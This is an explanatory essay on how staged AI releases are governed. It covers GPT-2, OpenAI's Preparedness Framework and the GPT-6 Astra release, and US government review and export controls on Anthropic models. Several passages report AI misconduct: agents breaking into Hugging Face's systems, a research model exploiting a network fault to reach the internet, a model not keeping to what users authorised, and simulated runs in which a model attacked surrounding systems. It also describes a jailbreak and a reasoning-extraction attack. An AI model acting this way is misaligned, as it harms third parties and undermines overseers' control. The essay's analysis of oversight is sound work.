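# Staged AI releases without fixed external requirements: who should decide when a model is ready?

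## What is a staged release, and what counts as a requirement?

In a staged release, a developer makes an artificial intelligence (AI) system available in steps, increasing its capability or widening access, with time between steps to find problems. For example, a developer may let its own staff use a new model first, then a few selected customers, then everyone. At the decision point between steps, called a stage gate, somebody has to judge whether the system is ready to move on. AI developers largely choose both the steps and the standard for each gate. People in AI governance disagree about whether developers can rely on their own technical judgement for these choices or need outside requirements or checks. The question is also an old one in engineering, because governments and companies have built missile defences and other complex systems without fixed requirements.

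### The release of GPT-2

The practice got its name from the release of GPT-2, a language model that the research company OpenAI announced in February 2019. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, so it can continue any opening a user gives it. GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages and could write a fairly coherent story or news report several paragraphs long, though a good sample often took a few tries. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the file of weights and a suitable computer can run the model, and AI researchers at the time normally published that file with their papers.

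OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It said it was withholding the larger versions because people might use them to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

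At that point there was no schedule and no condition for going further, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, observes that the February decision looked like a partial release. The phrase "staged release" arrived in May, when OpenAI put out a version with 355 million parameters and explained that larger ones would follow, so that people had time to study each before the next. A version with 774 million came in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. (OpenAI's first counts for the three smaller models were slightly lower: 117, 345 and 762 million.)

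A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that almost all of the company's release decisions began with staff trying out the model. In this case, they had generated fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and the quality alarmed them. The same person admitted that OpenAI also had symbolic and competitive motives. It wanted to change publication habits before the stakes rose, and it wanted to frame the subject first, because Google researchers had just mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting use of a similar system.

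In May OpenAI listed some of the factors it had considered in deciding to release the 355-million-parameter version. These included how easily various users could generate coherent text with a given size of model, how soon others would build the same thing, evidence of real-world use, demand for good uses, and the views of outside experts. OpenAI did not attach a number to any of them. Four research organisations also studied the models, including the full one before its release. Cornell University studied how readily readers believed the models' text, a terrorism centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the models, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect the text.

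Their findings were mixed. In August OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times, although a person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. By November the Cornell researchers had credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the medium version, 6.72 for the large one and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI treated the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the full model. That is a reasonable inference about the added risk, but it takes the large model, which was already in circulation, as the baseline, so it doesn't establish whether 6.72 had been acceptable in the first place.

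The Middlebury researchers showed that further training on a chosen body of text (fine-tuning) could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had written in August that a working detector of GPT-2's text would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. The detector it published in November caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which OpenAI judged too low for use without other safeguards. It still released the full model, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse but could not be aware of every threat.

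Nobody had made 99.9 per cent a condition of release, so the company broke no rule. In August it had said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the model then available, might change its plan, but it did not specify which findings or how much misuse would do so.

Meanwhile OpenAI was losing control of the decision. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some cooperated. The Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington, staged the release of its own text generator, Grover. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he would publish a replica in deliberate defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking with the company and others. Other groups did not cooperate. Before the end of August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published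 the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter replica they had built at Brown University, more than two months before OpenAI's own full release.

CSET reported that many researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as a bid for media attention and a blow to academic openness, while people in AI policy mostly approved. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that publicity is a better defence than secrecy against deceptive technologies, because they lose much of their power once the public knows about them. If OpenAI did think a delay was necessary, he wrote, it should commit to a release date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce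 and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a fast.ai essay, set out a case for release, but its writer did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

The more damaging objection was that others could replicate the model. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown group, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that staging had achieved little for a system so easy to copy, but thought the precedent might be useful. Huyen's view seems about right, because the objection is much weaker for a model that only a handful of companies can afford to train than for GPT-2, which a few students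 could rebuild.

Shevlane raises a difficulty that would remain even if cost were not a problem. Staging makes sense only for a capability that is both risky and new, but AI research advances in small increments, so somebody must decide which increment is dangerous. One researcher mocked OpenAI on Twitter, writing "So it's dangerous now" and citing GPT-2's slim lead on a standard test of word prediction.

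### From larger models to wider access

With GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI stopped releasing weights. Users instead sent text to the company's servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and got the model's reply back. When developers release weights for download, the natural cautious approach is to publish a weaker model before a stronger one. Keeping the model on their own machines lets them offer the same model to more people, or with fewer limits, as their confidence grows. "Staged release" now mostly has this second sense, and the term has become vaguer because it implies no particular interval or test.

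*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and staged release is one of them. Four stages are enough to follow a single model over time: internal use, selected users, general access, and published weights.

The stages differ most in how far a developer can reverse them. During internal use, the company can switch the model off. When selected users have access through a hosted service, it can cancel accounts, limit the number of requests and watch for suspicious ones. It can still close the service after opening it to the general public, but by then many more people will have used the model, and closing the service does not undo what they did with it. Publishing the weights cannot be reversed, because copies spread beyond anyone's control. Users can also remove the safety filters. Restricting downloads to approved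 researchers helps only somewhat, as Solaiman notes, because researchers share files with one another.

A leak can also make a model fully open before its developer intends. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman finds that more open systems are easier for outsiders to audit but harder for anyone to control. A developer who waits for the fullest independent scrutiny may therefore get it only after publishing the weights, which it cannot undo.

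### Requirements, goals, oversight and judgement

Discussions of AI releases often confuse four things, and an example helps to separate them. Suppose a company called Alder has a model that writes software. Fifty selected customers have used it for a month, and Alder now wants to release it to everyone. Alder's staff send the model 1,000 requests for working attack code, and it refuses 970 of them.

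If a government agency ruled a year earlier that such a model must refuse 990 before general access, Alder faces a fixed external requirement. Alder has not met it, so the model stays with the fifty customers until the figure improves. If Alder's managers chose the 990 figure themselves, it is a goal, and they may lower it to serve other aims. They might decide that 970 is enough because a competitor launches next week, or (a better reason) because a stricter filter would also turn away honest programmers testing their own systems.

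Oversight is checking by someone outside the development team. Suppose an independent assessor writes 1,000 new requests and the model refuses only 910. The assessor has learned something important about Alder's test, whether or not any rule requires 990. If no outsider is involved, only internal technical judgement remains. Alder's engineers look at the 970 result, the month of customer logs and their own experience, and conclude that the model is ready.

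Two intermediate cases are easy to misread. In the first, Alder may publish a promise not to launch below 990. This is firmer than a private goal, because breaking it would do some damage to the company's reputation. But however exact the number, it is not an external requirement, because the people who made the promise can rewrite it in the week the test result comes in. In the second, an agency may have the power to approve or refuse each launch on the evidence, without writing down a figure beforehand. Alder then needs an outsider's approval but still faces no fixed requirement.

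### Three kinds of rule

Even a law that binds the developer may not contain a requirement like the 990 refusals. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrast three ways of regulating a firm. Technology-based rules prescribe the means, such as requiring every company in Alder's position to install a certain type of filter. Performance-based rules prescribe the result and leave the means open, so Alder could use any filter as long as its model refused 990 requests. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces this approach back at least to the Code of Hammurabi. Management-based rules prescribe planning, so Alder would have to work out how people could misuse its model, write down what it will do about that, and follow the plan.

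Coglianese and Lazer drew their cases of management-based regulation from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. GPT-2 shows why the approach is attractive for a new technology. A rule about results needs a measurable result and a defensible limit, and in 2019 nobody could have justified a maximum credibility score of 6.5 over one of 7. A rule about means would have had to name a detector that worked, and there was none. A legislator could have required little besides planning.

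The drawback of management-based regulation is that it gives the firm much of the power to decide. In a working paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) described it as a shift of policy discretion from the regulator to the regulated. In their 2003 article, they add that regulators have to intervene at several stages of production, and that "good management" is ambiguous. A regulator can establish that Alder has a plan and has followed it, but judging whether the plan is good is much harder. If the regulator lacks the staff to do so, the arrangement comes close to internal judgement with added documentation.

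### Three questions for every case

Since an arrangement's label reveals so little, it is better to ask who sets the standard, who checks whether it has been met, and who can stop the next step. The answers are fairly clear for GPT-2. OpenAI set the standard, which was a loose list of considerations. It also did much of the checking, with help from four outside organisations it had brought in as partners. Only OpenAI could stop its next release, and it had no power to stop releases by other developers.

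The answers can vary independently, so a release without a fixed requirement can still have oversight. Except for GPT-2, the arrangements below are the options open to Alder.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard? | Fixed external requirement? | Who checks? | Who can stop the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal judgement alone | Developer | No | Developer | Developer |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | No | OpenAI and four research partners | OpenAI, for its own model only |
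| Management-based rule | Developer, in a plan the law demands | No, only a duty to plan | Regulator, against the plan | Regulator, if the law gives it that power |
| Case-by-case approval | Agency, at the time of the decision | No | Agency | Agency |
| Performance rule with self-certification | Agency, in advance | Yes | Developer | Developer, unless the agency learns of a breach |

Case-by-case approval is the tightest control in the table, but it involves no fixed requirement. Self-certification uses a fixed, external number but gives the agency less control, because if Alder tests its own model with its own 1,000 requests, the agency may never learn of the 910.

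## How do developers decide when a model moves to the next stage?

Several AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, now publish a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities they test for, which safeguards those abilities require, and who decides. These frameworks are much firmer than the list of considerations OpenAI used for GPT-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every step from a test result to a launch. The company published the first version in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply the framework's highest level for the first time, to GPT-6 Astra.

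### From a test result to a launch

OpenAI built the framework around severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which OpenAI promises stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

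At OpenAI, the decision begins with automated tests. Staff run them on any frontier model the company plans to release, and on any agent (a model that acts through software tools) that goes well beyond earlier ones, even if only employees will use it. They test a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the model's refusals. OpenAI still treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools may appear later. Specialists can then study the model more closely, for instance by trying to misuse it.

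Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. For each automated test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that indicates a model may have crossed a threshold. The group weighs this score with all the other evidence, including any doubts about the tests themselves, before making a finding. It may find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for closer study.

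If the model has crossed a threshold, staff identify how the planned release could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each route. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and how well it must work. They treat misuse by customers separately from harm the model might cause on its own. They can limit misuse by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests or giving access only to trusted customers. To guard against harmful actions by the model itself, they can monitor it and limit what it can access.

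The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for this. The group can recommend the release, ask for more tests or propose tighter conditions. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still dealing with the risk.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse them. But a launch does not have to wait for the board, so the directors must notice a bad decision before they can reverse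 it.

### Where the wording binds

OpenAI uses its firmest wording for safeguards. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level must have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The rule for Critical cybersecurity is stricter still, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level.

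Other parts of OpenAI's framework are worded more loosely. OpenAI will have outsiders test a model if it decides that the release warrants it and if suitable testers are available. The advisory group may seek independent opinions but does not have to. OpenAI promises to publish its results for major releases, though it may redact or summarise them. It also promises to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it. The leaders who make the release decisions also approve changes to the framework, so they could remove the instruction to halt that binds them. That instruction is therefore a published promise of the kind Alder might make about its 990 refusals.

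### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI had been treating models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then reviewed the work case by case to decide what could safely resume.

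On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, citing internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments, but it gave no scores. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

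Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. But the framework calls for a halt at the Critical level, not a slowdown. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical and had only failed to rule it out. For a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level, the framework calls for extreme caution and extra safeguards during development, which is consistent with a partial pause.

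On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

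OpenAI also described a rule for stopping work already under way. When its monitoring software raises the most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The release procedure does not default to stopping when there is doubt. An advisory group that is unsure about a safeguard can ask for more tests, but the chief executive may still accept the remaining risk and go ahead.

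On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run. A few days later, it said it had first introduced new safety and security requirements for the training environment. In mid-August, it had also wanted more evidence of alignment (that a model acts as its developers intend) before proceeding. It later published several results on Astra's behaviour but did not say which, if any, had justified the restart. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

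On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, this time with published evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. Its training data might have included those flaws, so staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and found two previously unknown flaws during it. When experts then set it to work on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

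The expert-led results matter most because the threshold concerns unknown flaws, and a perfect score on known flaws is weaker evidence that a model has reached it. The threshold also refers to "many" well-protected systems, while OpenAI described detailed results for two. Given the remaining doubt, the company seems to have chosen caution.

In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also built a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

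These are large improvements over the earlier model. However, under the framework, staff set a level that each safeguard must reach, and OpenAI did not include that level in the post, so readers can't tell whether 91.5, up from 59, is high enough. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2019, when it compared the full GPT-2 with the version already in circulation.

OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September. According to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a limited set of organisations would get the model first, followed over the coming days by paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. This left little time to learn from the first users. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. It planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, but set no date for lifting the restriction.

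Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate should have made the release decision after hearing from the advisory group. In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI attributed every decision to "we" and mentioned neither the group nor the board's committee. Both bodies may have done their work, but an outsider cannot tell from the posts.

Whether OpenAI obeyed its own instruction to halt is less clear. It could resume once it had "specified" safeguards and security standards for the Critical level. It wrote stricter requirements in August, and if those count as the Critical standard, it kept its promise. But the framework contains detailed security controls only for the High level. OpenAI had written in it that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, and Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI can still defend its conduct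 under the letter of the framework, mainly because the framework lets OpenAI decide what a Critical standard is and when it has specified one.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Astra's planned successor did not reach public release. On 20 September, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), a research model in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. During that pause, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

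Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised that same quality in GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most aligned model to date. A newer model in the same line had evidently not kept the improvement, or did not show it reliably enough.

The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it tended to behave, which OpenAI's capability thresholds could not have caught because they measure what a model is able to do. The framework covers such tendencies under safeguards, where staff can argue that a model is safe because it consistently follows instructions. In August OpenAI had also begun to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The company later said that shelving the model was its own decision, made because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

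The episode counts in favour of internal judgement, since a developer stopped a launch planned for the following month because of its own tests. But it doesn't give outsiders a rule they could apply to the next model, because "more time" doesn't specify how well a model must behave.

OpenAI did not hold back the whole generation. On 26 October it introduced GPT-6.1 Sol and published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the one for GPT-6 Astra. By late November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described the safeguards on a GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them protects the model's hidden reasoning, which a competitor or criminal could use to train a copy without the original's safeguards. Automated attackers had extracted that reasoning in 54.0 per cent of attempts on average from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 per cent from GPT-6.2 Astra. So OpenAI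 had approved the original Astra for release with a weakness that it later thought worth closing almost completely.

### A review between stages, and a missing rewrite

The April 2025 framework focuses on the point just before external release. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was more worried about what models might do inside the company. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sealed-off computing environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, it becomes available to people and organisations more broadly.

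The protections change from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on confinement and monitoring because it does not yet know how the model will behave. Once employees have the model, it may have access to the wider internet, company messages and internal code, so safety depends less on confinement and more on how the model behaves. An error at the first gate is easier to correct than one at the second. According to ITHome's summary of the post, OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

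OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. For the move from research to internal use, this requirement goes further than the 2025 framework, which covers internal use mainly for unusually capable agents and large-scale deployments. But the post is less clear about who must review the decision. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, whereas the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for reviewing each deployment within its scope. Read literally, the post's wording would let a model advance without the advisory group seeing it, though OpenAI may have meant only that minor decisions need not go to the most senior reviewers.

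OpenAI has proposed a similarly worded rule for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Outsiders will not fill that gap soon either. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine parts of its safety work, but none of them will check whether the company keeps its own commitments, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

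All these changes should eventually appear in the framework itself. On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" it, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the rewrite was already under way and that much of the text dated from 2023.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November. At the end of September it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices. The posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include a revised description of how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) explains how its practices match new laws in California and the European Union, but it was published in May, before the promise, and names the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

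If the April 2025 text was still in force, OpenAI was selling a Critical model under a document with no published standard for Critical models. That matters less for Astra, whose safeguards OpenAI described at some length, than for later models. Their developers will have no Critical standard to apply, only an instruction to halt until one is written.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The two share a common design, and OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. But *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to pause development without adequate safeguards. OpenAI still had its instruction to halt, at least on paper.

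On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Anthropic the first AI company to take such an approach with a new model. A source told Axios that OpenAI was by then preparing its own cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. Google later restricted the initial release of its Gemini 4 Argon model as well.

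Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by customer, while OpenAI restricted Astra mostly by ability, offering the model widely but holding back its most advanced cybersecurity work. Anthropic's method is simpler to enforce, since a company without an account cannot misuse the model, but it also prevents everyone else from using the model for harmless work. OpenAI's method lets millions of people use Astra for ordinary work, but the company has to recognise dangerous requests. In OpenAI's own tests, 8.5 per cent of the requests designed to trick the model got past its refusals, leaving filters and monitoring to catch them.

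## What do governments require before a release?

OpenAI chose the steps of Astra's release, but the US government had a chance to examine the model first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted Astra for federal review and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public does not know what standard Astra had to meet, or whether there was one. The government keeps its tests secret, and neither it nor OpenAI has to disclose the results.

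Governments in the United States and Europe now ask developers for several things around a release, such as early access, a published plan or a report on the new model. They rarely specify how safe the model has to be.

### Executive Order 14409

The federal review comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order instructs federal agencies and requires nothing of developers.

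The agencies had 60 days to build a classified benchmark that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. In the same 60 days, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

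The access lasts for up to 30 days and, under the order's text, comes before the developer releases the model to trusted partners. That is earlier than many news reports implied. CBS News, for example, described it as a window before public release. Officials can therefore see a model before its first outside customers do, and they have a say in who those customers are. But the order sets no minimum period and doesn't say what happens if the reviewers find something alarming. It also rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

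A draft of the order that Trump declined to sign in May set the window at 90 days, and an early version would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to pre-release testing with the Commerce Department's testing centre, which in June 2026 was still the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements by the time of the order, as The Decoder noted in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The order added a classified threshold, assigned the NSA to apply it, and gave officials a role in choosing early users.

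The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identified three ways a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. The briefing added that the order left unclear what resources the technical work would have.

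### The framework nobody has published

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this to CBS News on 3 August but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The developers were due to hear about it at a White House meeting on 4 August, and before the meeting even OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had not seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

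The little that is known of the contents comes mostly from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report based on three people connected with the order. According to that report, the government reviews only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. The models are held in a secure environment, and the developer's own staff can make only limited use of them during the 30 days. Politico's sources said the review would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper software, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

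If the leaks are accurate, the framework exempts published weights, the one kind of release a developer cannot take back. The exemption does little harm as long as closed models are clearly the most capable. But The Decoder judged in June that Chinese open models were not far behind.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued the government over the secrecy. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported the group's criticisms on 3 September. By mid-September the group had 132 pages of records, which it shared with the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed.

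There is a case for keeping the reviews secret. Semafor's columnist argued that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the reviews mainly give the government early warning of new abilities in cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepted that reviewing models before release is reasonable but disagreed that everything about the review must be secret. She pointed out that US officials have for decades published the thresholds in export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods classified. Companies could then work out for themselves whether the rules applied to them.

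De Mooy has the stronger argument. Publishing the test questions would help developers train their models to pass, but naming the kind of ability that triggers a review would reveal much less. Currently, developers have to ask the government to find out whether a model is covered.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, his Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic had released them on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

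On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) identified the office responsible as the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

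The letter gave no details of the security concern, which Anthropic complained about in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

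Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, two of them from other companies, found the same flaws in tests. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find some jailbreaks, because no developer knew how to prevent them all. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new.

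The government's side is harder to establish. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, that a Chinese group had gained access to the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw. This account comes from Tom's Hardware by way of the website AI Catalog. The claim about the Chinese group is the most serious, and Anthropic addresses it in neither of its two statements.

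Officials had reason to care about Fable 5's safeguards. As the Center for AI Safety noted in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic had decided that the version without them was too great a cyber risk to release publicly. A jailbreak that fully removed the safeguards would have undermined the justification for releasing Fable 5. Judging by the published evidence, this jailbreak fell far short of that. Anthropic made the comparison with weaker models itself, but other researchers with access to the Amazon report could repeat it fairly easily. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

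The Commerce Department allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed, in return for the lifting of restrictions on its models, to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic separately promised the government expanded early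 access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it would probably have shared its next model anyway. But although it could have refused at the start of June without breaking any agreement with Lutnick, it could no longer safely refuse by the end of the month.

### How voluntary is the voluntary review?

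The order's ban on licensing did not protect Anthropic because the ban applies only to the powers in the same section. Export law is separate and restricts who may receive a technology, so officials can use it without first showing that a product fails a safety standard. Lutnick wrote on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" to export the two models, so the government had required one for 18 days.

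The government also influenced a release without a formal order. In late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full launch. Altman wrote that the company did not consider this process quite optimal. De Mooy put the restricted period at two weeks and noted that nobody had published the criteria for choosing the partners. She thought developers were probably cooperating because resisting would be worse for them.

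Purchasing gives the government another kind of leverage. On 5 June Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so the government is a large potential customer. It can also affect a developer's sales to other customers. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label, and the case was unresolved when Tom's Hardware reported on the order in June.

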